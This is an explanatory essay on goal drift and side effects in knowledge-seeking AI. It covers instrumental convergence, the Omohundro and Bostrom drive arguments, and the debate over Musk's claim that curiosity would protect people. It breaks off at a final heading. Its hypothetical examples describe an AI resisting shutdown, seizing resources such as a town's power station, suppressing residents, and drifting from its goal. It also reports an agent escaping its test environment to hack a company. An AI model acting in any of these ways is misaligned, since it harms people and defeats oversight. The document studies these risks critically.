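# Goal drift and unintended side effects in AI systems that seek knowledge

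## What a knowledge-seeking AI is and how it could do harm without meaning to

A knowledge-seeking AI is an artificial intelligence system that people have built, trained or instructed to find things out. Some researchers recommend giving AI this job because it seems relatively safe. Others hold that a capable enough system could do serious damage while doing it, even though nobody asked for the damage and the system has no hostility to anyone. Theorists were debating this before any machine could do research, as some now can.

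Suppose a water authority instructs an AI to learn all it can about a lake and to answer questions about it. The authority gives the AI a sampling boat, a string of sensors, an account for buying laboratory tests and computing time, and a web page where anglers, farmers and the authority's staff can ask questions.

The lake AI is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, observes the results, and uses them to choose its next action. It sends the boat to the north shore, finds less oxygen there than its model of the lake predicted, and picks the next trip accordingly. Agency comes in degrees. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is, and its "affordances", the range of things it can do. Without the boat and the purchasing account, the lake AI would be just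 as intelligent but much less of an agent.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The authority's instruction contains two candidates, knowledge of the lake and good answers for the people who ask, and much of the system's behavior depends on which one it ends up with. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal, such as fuel for the boat, more computing time, or a permit to net fish. A *side effect* is a change in the world that the goal did not call for and the designers did not want, such as the mud that the propeller stirs up over a spawning bed. *Goal drift* is a system's departure over time from the goal it was given or first pursued. The lake AI has drifted if, after a year, it leaves the anglers' questions unanswered because answering takes time away from sampling.

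An *oracle* is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. The authority would have an oracle if its staff ran the boat and the sensors, and the AI only read the data and answered questions.

### What "knowledge-seeking" can mean

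In the mathematical literature, a knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical definition. Orseau proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) to address a weakness in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI maximises rewards, so someone has to supply them. Orseau's agent needs no external rewards because its goal is to explore its whole world optimally. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained the appeal of this goal. An agent can fake rewards by tampering with whatever delivers them, but it cannot fake knowledge, because it learns nothing from information it planted itself.

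The 2011 agent worked only in worlds without randomness. In other worlds it could mistake noise for information and, in Orseau's example, stare forever at a television tuned to no channel. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that maximises information gain, the amount (in bits) by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about which world it is in. At the lake, such an agent would list every lake this one might be, with a probability for each, and choose the trips it expected to narrow the list most. No computer could run the full version, which considers every computable world. Existing versions are tiny, such as those Aslanides (2017) programmed in *AIXIjs*, which walk around a maze of ten squares by ten.

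Engineers can also train a system to be curious. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In curiosity training, those rewards come from the program's own model of its surroundings. The program earns reward when the model predicts wrongly, is uncertain, or is improving. A lake AI trained this way would earn reward for trips with results its model had not predicted.

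Such systems exist today, mostly in simulation. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) built 24 internal rewards, including curiosity, into one learning program. They let it explore simulated bodies, a simulated kitchen and Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, without a task. Then they tested whether what it had learned helped with tasks it had not practised. With simulated bodies, where the program read the positions of its own joints, many of the rewards did as well as training on the task itself. In Craftax, where it had only images, the best reward reached 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task. Curiosity did best overall. However, the designers used curiosity to get a good model of the world, and used a separate part of the program to carry out the tasks. Training with a curiosity reward does not by itself show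 that the finished system has knowledge as its final goal.

The knowledge-seeking AI that people use in practice is the language-model agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools. Users typically state the goal in ordinary language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the tools. OpenAI (2025) began selling an agent called "deep research", which takes a single prompt, then finds and combines hundreds of online sources into a report. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People remain central to the company's research.

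*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that these agents are not curious, because the model inside the agent stays fixed while it works and only its input text changes. The paper would reserve the word "curious" for a system that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions by how much they should improve the predictions, and retains the improvement afterwards. An open-ended curious system also chooses what to investigate.

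If fish in the lake died off, an ordinary research agent might produce ten explanations and test them in arbitrary order, while a curious one would first run the test that best distinguished between them. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a language model can do some of this within its input text, without any change to the model. If it can, arguments about an unlimited drive to gather information apply only indirectly to today's research agents. Arguments about the means an agent uses, or about missing limits, already apply to them.

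### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues stress that the AIs in their catastrophic scenarios cause harm by trying to achieve their goals, not out of malice like a fictional villain's. They compare these AIs to humans, who are driving other species to extinction without intending to. At the lake, harm could come from the means the system uses, from a change in its goal, or from the lack of a stopping point.

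An AI instructed only to gain knowledge about a lake could harm the lake and the people who use it. It could find out how many fish live in a bay by poisoning the bay and counting the dead fish. Its instruction gives it no reason to avoid killing them, and an exact count is better than an estimate. Simulating the currents would use computing time and money that others then couldn't use. Swimmers disturb the sensors, so the AI would get cleaner data if fewer people swam. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since a system that is shut down in March learns nothing about the lake in April. Bengio and colleagues include self-preservation and greater control over one's surroundings among the instrumental goals that help with almost any final goal.

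How much harm a knowledge-seeking agent can do depends partly on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for AI agents, traces past incidents to agents that could do irreversible things, such as send emails, run code, or change databases. If an AI studying a lake has to ask a clerk for each water sample, it cannot poison a bay on its own, though it can still ask the clerk for something unwise.

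Harm can also come from a change in the goal itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, single out a form of drift called intrinsification, in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Suppose the lake AI starts buying computing time in order to answer questions. The purchases help, its records fill up with them, and eventually it buys computing time even when no question requires it. When toxic algae later bloom near the beach and a parent asks whether the water is safe, the question has to wait behind a simulation that nobody requested.

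Replacing a system that has drifted from its goal may not help. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents mostly keep to their goal under pressure, but often drift when they continue from the records of a weaker agent that had drifted. If an authority bought a better AI and gave it the old one's log, the new AI could drift too.

A system can also have the wrong goal from the start, without any drift. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later. If collecting more samples always improved the answers during testing, nobody could have distinguished a system that pursued answers from one that pursued samples. Their behaviour would differ only once more samples stopped helping. To an observer, this looks the same as drift, but it needs a different remedy, because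 keeping a goal stable doesn't help if the goal was wrong.

The remaining route to harm is that the system never stops investigating, even if its methods are mild and its goal stays the same. The goal "learn all you can" is never finished, because the lake changes every day and even settled facts can be made slightly more certain. After measuring the deepest point to the centimetre, the system can measure it again and become slightly surer. One of Aslanides's agents had visited every square of the maze it could reach long before step 200, but it was still exploring at that step because, under its model, there was still a little to learn. This does no harm in a maze. At the lake, however, the nets go out every night, and a survey that the fish population could easily survive for a week empties the lake over ten years.

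The same thing happens with much more modest goals than total knowledge. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists faulty stopping conditions among the ordinary ways a well-meaning owner's agent causes trouble. Its example is a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests.

### How this differs from misuse and from plain error

Misuse requires somebody who seeks the harm, such as a poacher who asks the lake AI where the last sturgeon spawn and gets a correct answer. Chocron and colleagues classify harm as intentional or unintentional by the intent of the person or company that deploys the agent. They count as unintentional the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their distinction covers what people intended but not what the system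 was pursuing. Here, harm "without meaning to" is damage that nobody intended and that was no part of the system's goal. The AI that poisons the bay to count the dead fish chooses the poison, but killing the fish is not its goal.

All three routes pass this test, since the authority wanted a fish count, prompt answers and a thorough survey. Some cases are borderline. If a vandal plants a sentence on a web page that redirects the lake AI to some other purpose, the AI's goal has changed and the authority is innocent, but this counts as misuse because the vandal intended the harm.

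An AI makes a plain error when it gets something wrong, as when the lake AI trusts a broken sensor and tells swimmers that the water is clean. *How are AI agents used?* groups mistakes and misalignment together as erroneous or unintended actions, but in the lake examples an action can be unintended without being a mistake. The system that poisoned the bay was right about what poison does, and its count was accurate. When the stopping point is missing, every measurement may be sound, and whoever wrote "all you can" made the error, if there was one. Drift is closest to error because the system has mistaken a means for its end, though everything it believes about the lake may still be true.

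The distinction matters in practice because better sensors and a more capable model make plain errors rarer but don't make the goal account for the fish. A more capable system is also better at finding methods that its owners never thought to forbid.

People who accept all this still disagree about how dangerous a knowledge-seeking AI would be. Some think seeking knowledge is dangerous by default, because more resources and fewer obstacles help with almost any question. Others think a curious AI would protect people, since people are among the most interesting things to study. A third view is that an AI that only answers questions is safe. These views differ on four questions: what an agent that pursued only information would do, whether an AI's goal stays the same, whether anyone can set effective limits on the search, and what AI agents looking for answers have done in practice.

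## The argument that seeking knowledge is dangerous by default

The case that a knowledge-seeking AI is dangerous by default rests on the broader claim that almost any goal becomes dangerous in a capable enough system. The best-known early example, a chess robot, comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The paper argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

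Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to reach a goal by taking the actions most likely to reach it. A robot built to win chess games can't win any once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would pay for tutors, and to get both early so that it can use them for longer. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extended this reasoning to breaking into computers, robbing banks and, if the roboticist kept trying to unplug the robot, killing the roboticist. The robot would bear the roboticist no malice, but its goal includes no penalty for murder. Omohundro expected such systems to pursue information in the same way, by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. A chess robot would seek information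 only to help it win, whereas a system built to find things out would seek it as its main activity.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this claim its current name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because doing so helps them pursue their other goals, without feeling an urge to file.

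Bostrom paired this with a second thesis, orthogonality, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so being intelligent would not make a system kind. The paper's closing example is a superintelligence whose only goal is a form of pure inquiry, calculating the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most decimals, but if it came to expect more decimals from a world without people, it would change its behaviour at once.

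### Minsky's machine

An older thought experiment comes even closer to a machine that seeks knowledge. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs faster. The engineer Eric Drexler, in a recollection reproduced on Longterm Wiki, says Minsky made a similar remark around 1990, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might come to want the resources of the universe converted into computers. Minsky nonetheless found such outcomes hard to take seriously, because he expected people to test AI a good deal before using it.

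Bostrom retold the story in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the solar system in place of the Earth. In this version, the AI turns all the matter it can reach into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. Bostrom called the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which a system fills the space available to it with equipment that serves its goal, eliminating people as a side effect.

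The danger of Minsky's machine comes entirely from the means it would use to reach its goal. The goal itself is only to answer one yes-or-no question that no one would think of as political or dangerous, and the machine would have no further use for the Earth once it had the answer.

### Why answering questions already involves steering the world

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this reasoning applies to systems that only answer questions as well as to robots. People who propose such a system often say that it would need no goals at all. Yudkowsky responds that very few of the things a system could say are correct answers, so to find one it has to choose which observations to make, how to condense them and which line of reasoning to follow. The goal of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals,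 including finding better problem-solving methods, improving the system's own code and getting the information it needs.

Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because answering feels effortless. When asked the time, a person glances at a watch and says "seven-thirty". They don't notice wanting anything, but they bought the watch, and as a baby they learned to turn their head.

The LessWrong entry on oracles extends the argument to computing power, which also helps a system reach correct beliefs. A question-answering system might therefore turn all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to make its answers slightly more accurate.

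Yudkowsky also considered an obvious fix, a rule that gives infinitely negative value to any effect the AI has on the world except through its answers. But an AI moves electrons when it thinks, and its spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things in the next room. Every plan therefore scores minus infinity, and the AI can't use the scores to choose between plans. Yudkowsky concluded that "do nothing except answer" is much harder to specify than it sounds, not that nobody could build an oracle.

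This argument has a gap. Picking a correct answer out of many wrong ones takes a powerful search, but a program can search very hard while its data and computing time stay fixed. It can go out and get more information only if it has some way to act in the world. The lake AI from the previous section does, since it can send out the boat, buy a laboratory test and rent more computers when a parent asks whether the water is safe.

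In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) respond to Elon Musk's plan to build an AI that seeks the truth. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people "are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. People do produce truths, but they also sleep and raise children, and they need farmland, housing and electricity. A system that valued only truths would compare what people produce with what instruments and computers could produce from the same land and electricity, and people would be safe only if they always produced more.

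### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system's final goal is to gain knowledge, and what happens to people counts for nothing in that goal, or for very little.
2. The system compares the plans open to it and carries out the one it expects to yield the most knowledge.
3. More matter, energy, computing power and running time always yield at least some more knowledge.
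4. People are using some of these resources, and the system is able to take them.
5. Taking them gains the system more knowledge than it would get by buying them or doing without.

Conclusion: the system takes resources that people need, and people come to harm although harming them was no part of its goal.

Suppose the AI at the lake wants to know how the currents move. It divides the water into small blocks and simulates the flow between them. Halving the width of the blocks makes eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. Four halvings take about 65,000 times the original computation. The town beside the lake has a power station that could power more computers. The residents would object to losing it, and they can also switch the AI off, which would end the study. If the AI meets all five premises, it takes the power station,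 stops the residents from interfering, and learns more about the currents.

The conclusion follows logically from the five premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016) states each drive as a conditional, such as that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. Whether a real system meets the "if" depends on how people build it, including what it cares about, whether it maximises, and what it can reach. Whether the system gains more by taking resources than by trading for them depends on how strong everyone else is. The premise about resources is partly a matter of logic, since an ideal agent can ignore resources it has no use for and so is never worse off for having them. Whether extra resources help it learn more depends on the subject.

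Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the logical part. Their model divides the world into regions. The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region, and it can spend resources from one region in any other. The agent may be indifferent to a region where people live. Every optimal plan still takes something from that region if there is a way of drawing on it that eventually returns at least as many resources as it uses, as a solar panel does, and that allows a better score elsewhere than the agent could reach without drawing on the region.

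"Something" could be very little, perhaps only the sunlight on a roof. Their harsher worked example is a toy world where each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about, and it can burn any digit for energy. If there are enough zeros elsewhere to work on, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

### Caring about people a little

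Orthogonality implies only that a knowledge-seeking AI could give people no weight. Bostrom says explicitly that this does not mean such a system would be easy to build. Designers who know the argument can try to give the system other concerns, as Omohundro recommended.

Caring a little about people might not be enough to protect them, though. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extended their theorem to an agent that cares somewhat about the region where people live. The agent still takes resources from the region whenever it gains more elsewhere than the region's condition could ever matter to it. Suppose the lake AI can learn 1,000 bits without the town's electricity and 1,010 with it, and that it values the difference between the best and worst states of the town at 5 bits. It takes the electricity. If it valued that difference at 20 bits, the theorem would no longer guarantee this. How well the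 AI's concern protects the town therefore depends on how much the AI could gain elsewhere, and a more capable system would find more uses for the electricity.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designers can choose these weights at all. They say nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and that training an AI to seek truth is not a way to make it robustly care about truth. This supports the premise that people would count for little, but it weakens the assumption that knowledge would be the final goal, because it means nobody knows how to build a pure truth-seeker that finds people inefficient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Musk's plan would probably fail to produce a truth-seeker, and their fallback argument is that if it succeeded, the result would be worse than Musk expects. To predict how actual systems will behave, their resource argument has to apply to whatever strange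 goals training produces, with truth as one example.

### Must the system be a maximiser?

Omohundro argued that AI systems would become maximisers even if nobody built them that way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel to the next city and end up where they started. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid every loss of this kind only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some score. Competitors look for such weaknesses and exploit them, so a system that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove its own before anybody found them.

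That argument proves less than it seems to. Bostrom observed that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Consistency also limits only the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. A perfectly consistent AI studying a lake could want one answer by Friday, worked out from Tuesday's samples, and have no other preferences. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* concedes the general point by listing exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

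Actual chess programs have played better than any human for decades, and none is known to have shut down other programs on its computer to free up memory. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University research project, explains this by arguing that a program's goal has meaning only inside the space the program searches. A chess program searches positions on a board, so its search does not include banks.

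Omohundro's claims cover only systems that can model the future effects of their actions, so ordinary chess programs are not counterexamples. Language-model agents are a problem for the Utrecht reply because they have a far wider space to search. An agent with a programming environment can represent the computer it runs on, its remaining budget and the person who might stop it. An agent that can think about these things does not necessarily choose whichever plan scores highest, but the behavior of chess programs is no longer much reason for reassurance.

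Real systems also can't fully maximise, because no computer could compare every plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and say that their model may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find. They reply that if a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region of its resources, a close enough approximation would probably do so too, once it could work out how. That seems right for systems that approximate maximisation, but it does not cover a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, an idea they trace to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon. They warn that such a system may not be safe either, since building a powerful new AI and setting it to work is one way to meet almost any standard.

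But the warning weakens the claim. A maximiser that meets the other four premises must take the power station, while a system that settles for good enough might take it or might send out the boat once more and stop. The danger from the second kind of system depends on which acceptable plans it tends to find first, which the argument doesn't cover. Of the five premises, the one that the system maximises is the most open to challenge. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, more cautiously claims that intelligent agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have instrumental incentives to seek power over people. Having such an incentive doesn't settle how strongly a given system will act on it.

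### Diminishing returns to learning

Learning usually gets harder as it goes on. The hundredth water sample from the same bay teaches much less than the first, so it seems absurd that an AI system would seize a power station to collect the ten-thousandth.

Bostrom answers that small gains are enough if the losses are smaller still. Suppose each extra day of computing removes half of the lake AI's remaining uncertainty about the currents. It gains half of what there is to learn on the first day, a quarter on the second and about a thousandth on the tenth. The gain never reaches zero, so if computing never sets back the system's goal, the system never stops. If each day also loses it the equivalent of a thousandth of the total, say because the boat sits idle, it stops after nine days. Diminishing returns therefore restrain the system only if continuing sets back its own goal, and the argument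 assumes that a blackout in the town does not.

The resources needed for expansion could also fall faster than the gains from it. Bostrom expects a mature technology to include spacecraft that build copies of themselves, so that one launch could eventually bring in resources from much of the reachable universe. Even a system that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to send them, because it could use those resources for better calculations and stronger defences at home. Giving less weight to the distant future would not stop it, because it would discount the resources spent on a late expedition by the same factor as the benefits.

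Bostrom's own conclusion is much milder for agents without such technology, which he says may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the investment. Every system that exists now is such an agent, and the lake AI would be too.

The argument also depends on what the system wants knowledge for. In the standard mathematical treatment, information that could not change any decision has no value. If the lake AI only wants to give the parent good advice about swimming, it has no use for another sample once no likely result would change the advice. If it wants knowledge for its own sake, or wants to be as certain as possible, it never reaches that point. So the premise that resources always help fits a final goal of knowledge much better than a final goal of being useful to the people who ask.

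### Taking and trading

Benson-Tilsen and Soares collect the views of several critics who argued that a clever system would not rob people. Mark Waser held that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AIs to behave well because they would gain from trade. Both parties can profit from an exchange even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

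Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that a system with abundant resources elsewhere, such as solar panels in the asteroid belt, could still have reason to strip the Earth as well, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since sunlight delivers on the order of ten million joules a day to each square metre of land, and living matter stores about ten times that daily amount per square metre. Their reply works only if the system can extract this energy using few resources, which is the point in dispute.

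Their reply on trade is more persuasive. In their model, the agent trades as long as trade gains it more than force would. Waser's view then holds while people are strong enough to make force less rewarding than trade, and it fails when the agent is much more powerful than all of humanity combined. The gains from trade don't protect people whose land is worth more to the agent than anything they could sell to it.

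Omohundro offered a counterargument in the abstract of a talk, published by Self-Aware Systems (2009). He pointed out that rivals can make themselves so complicated that competitors waste resources trying to track and outwit them. Such a conflict drains everyone, so all sides have a reason to prefer peace. The tactic also protects weaker parties to some degree, since posing a hard problem is easier than solving one (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P does not equal NP). Weaker parties could then coexist with stronger ones, but it is unclear how much weaker they could be, and people would have to build such defences before they needed them.

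The argument also assumes that the system would be able to take resources, which does not follow from its wanting knowledge. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the 2014 book's central argument, separately lists the premise that a superintelligence would be clever enough and physically able to take over everything on Earth, including people. Omohundro argues that restrictions might not withhold this ability for long, because an intelligent system would treat any barrier between it and its goal as another problem to solve.

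For the lake AI as the authority set it up, buying computing time is clearly better than stealing it. The AI has an account, computing time is for sale, and a break-in might lead the authority to shut it down. These reasons depend on the AI's circumstances and would apply equally to an AI with bad goals. The risk of shutdown would go away if the AI could break in without anyone noticing. Theft can benefit an AI long before it is stronger than humanity, just as burglary can benefit a person.

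### The Riemann hypothesis after November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and Alpöge said Claude was far ahead towards the end.

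The question that Minsky picked has therefore been settled without destroying the Earth. Part of his story turned out to be wrong. His machine sought supercomputers to search through proofs faster, on the assumption that enough searching would solve the problem. Alpöge and Claude instead needed a way to combine ideas from different parts of number theory. For this question, at least, a computer the size of the solar system would have given them almost no advantage over the ones they already had. A capable system also worked on a famous open problem under a person's direction and stopped when the proof was done. That counts against any version of the argument in which great ability at finding things out brings with it a drive to acquire resources.

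Omohundro and Bostrom made a narrower claim, about a system that has the answer as its final goal, picks whatever plan makes getting the answer most likely, and can take what it needs. Nothing in the accounts of the proof suggests that Claude was such a system, and Alpöge had no reason to make it one. The proof therefore doesn't count against their claim, but it shows that people can get an answer of this kind without such a system, which removes one reason to build one.

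Yudkowsky drew a more worrying lesson from the ability itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* presents that as one possibility, but also considers that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, AI is closer to being able to take what people are using than it was when Minsky told the story. But the proof gives no new evidence about whether anyone will build a system that would try to.

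## The argument that a curious AI would protect people

Elon Musk started an AI company, xAI, in 2023 with the stated mission of understanding the universe. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and doubts that people could stay in control of it. But he thinks an AI devoted to understanding would want people to survive, because they are among the most interesting things to understand. If he is right, the argument for danger fails because its first premise is that the goal of gaining knowledge gives little or no weight to what happens to people.

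### Musk's case

Musk presented the argument in July 2023, in a public audio discussion on Twitter about the new company. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids were probably less interesting, even combined. He preferred this plan to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI that learns what is good also learns the opposite, and might switch to it. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games.

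He gave a fuller version in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk* (2026). He argued that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It will also want to understand where humanity is going. Killing everyone would destroy that information, and the material and space people take up would yield only a few more robots or solar cells. The AI would learn less from these than from human minds, because they would be much like the ones it already had.

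In the same interview, Musk argued for data centres in space by noting that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that already collected most of the Sun's output would gain only about that fraction more by taking all of Earth's sunlight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued against Tipler that even a gain this small could give a maximiser a reason to take it. Musk's argument answers them better than Tipler's did, because the AI would also lose its only known example of a civilisation. If the AI values that example more than the extra sunlight, it leaves people alone even if it doesn't care about them.

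This argument works for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. Musk also told Patel that makers of gas turbines had sold out through 2030 and that companies would soon have chips they couldn't power. While AI runs on the same power stations as everyone else, it could gain a lot by pushing people aside. An AI at that stage would probably still need people to keep the power stations running, but that need would protect them only until robots could do the work.

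Musk has since added to the qualities he wants in AI. ThePrint reports that he told the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in a November 2025 interview that developers must ground AI in "truth, beauty, and curiosity" to avoid a dystopia. On the podcast Moonshots in January 2026, he said that truth would keep an AI from going insane, that curiosity would "foster any form of sentience", and that a sense of beauty would make for a great future. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes a post in which he said the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of beauty.

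Musk's example of insanity is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and also to keep them from learning about it, and, as Musk tells the story, it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reads it as a story about a machine that follows its instructions literally, which fits the plot at least as well. Of the three qualities, only curiosity comes with an argument for why people would survive. An honest AI could still kill people, and an AI with a sense of beauty might well prefer a landscape without them.

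Musk still held this view in late 2026. In July, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that the most important thing for AI safety was that an AI be truth-seeking and curious. In October, he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that a superintelligence would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching them from a distance and leaving them to their own affairs. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, he also describes human civilisation as a valuable sample for a curious AI to study.

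Musk doesn't claim certainty. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked to Isaacson, "I hope AI is nice to us." When The Economist's interviewer reminded him that he had recently put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he agreed that there was still a risk.

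### Schmidhuber and the origins of intelligence

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed some of the first curiosity rewards for learning programs around 1990. He has long argued in talks and interviews that advanced AIs would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation they came from, and would have a reason to protect both as long as they didn't fully understand them.

People are evidence of how intelligence arises, which gives a curious AI a better reason to keep them than their being more interesting than rocks. There is only one known case in which chemistry led to animals, animals to people, and people to AI. Much of the evidence about it is in living brains, languages and habits that nobody has fully recorded. If people died out, an AI that later thought of a new question about its origins could no longer study them to answer it.

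But Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity implies that this protection would be temporary. In that theory, something is interesting while the observer is still getting better at predicting it, and becomes boring once the observer has learned everything it can. In a 2017 interview with The Guardian, Schmidhuber said that AIs would eventually give people about as much attention as people give ants. He expects most of them to move into space, where there is far more energy and material, so people would be safe because the AIs had lost interest in them.

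Once curiosity no longer protected people, they would be relying on Tipler's argument that there are enough resources for everyone. Even then, they would be safe only until an AI wanted to use the land they live on.

### Why interest might not lead to care

The best-known criticism of Musk's plan came within days of the 2023 discussion. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. On the second point, he observed that scientists' great curiosity about fruit flies seldom turns out well for the flies.

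Alexander argues that even if an AI finds people interesting, it may not find them most interesting when they are happy. It might prefer to watch them suffer, or let half of them flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they had their answer, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

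A living society also isn't necessarily the best way to study people. An AI could dissect a few thousand of them, learn the general principles and simulate the rest, perhaps as crudely as the computer game SimCity simulates its citizens. If it wanted to study intelligent life in general, it might find an invented species more interesting and replace people with it. It might also be interested in different aspects of people than they are. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complicated thing about humans, it might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

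Patel raised similar objections with Musk in person, saying that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected areas for them instead. That is true, and it is his best real example of a more intelligent species sparing a less intelligent one. But curiosity wasn't the only motive. Many of the people who campaign for reserves feel sorry for the animals, and researchers curious about hepatitis spent decades infecting captive chimpanzees with it. Chimpanzees are still endangered. This history suggests that curiosity protects a species when sympathy comes with it, but Musk's plan was supposed to work without sympathy.

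Mowshowitz objects to the comparison with rocks because people are safe only if they are more interesting than everything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy. Being more interesting than Mars doesn't show that they are. Musk's point about identical robots doesn't help much, since an AI that valued variety could build robots that were all different. Mowshowitz also points out that if the AI wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer to find is "nowhere". The AI could make that answer true by ending humanity, much as the lake AI makes the fish easier to count by poisoning the bay.

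### Can people keep on being surprising?

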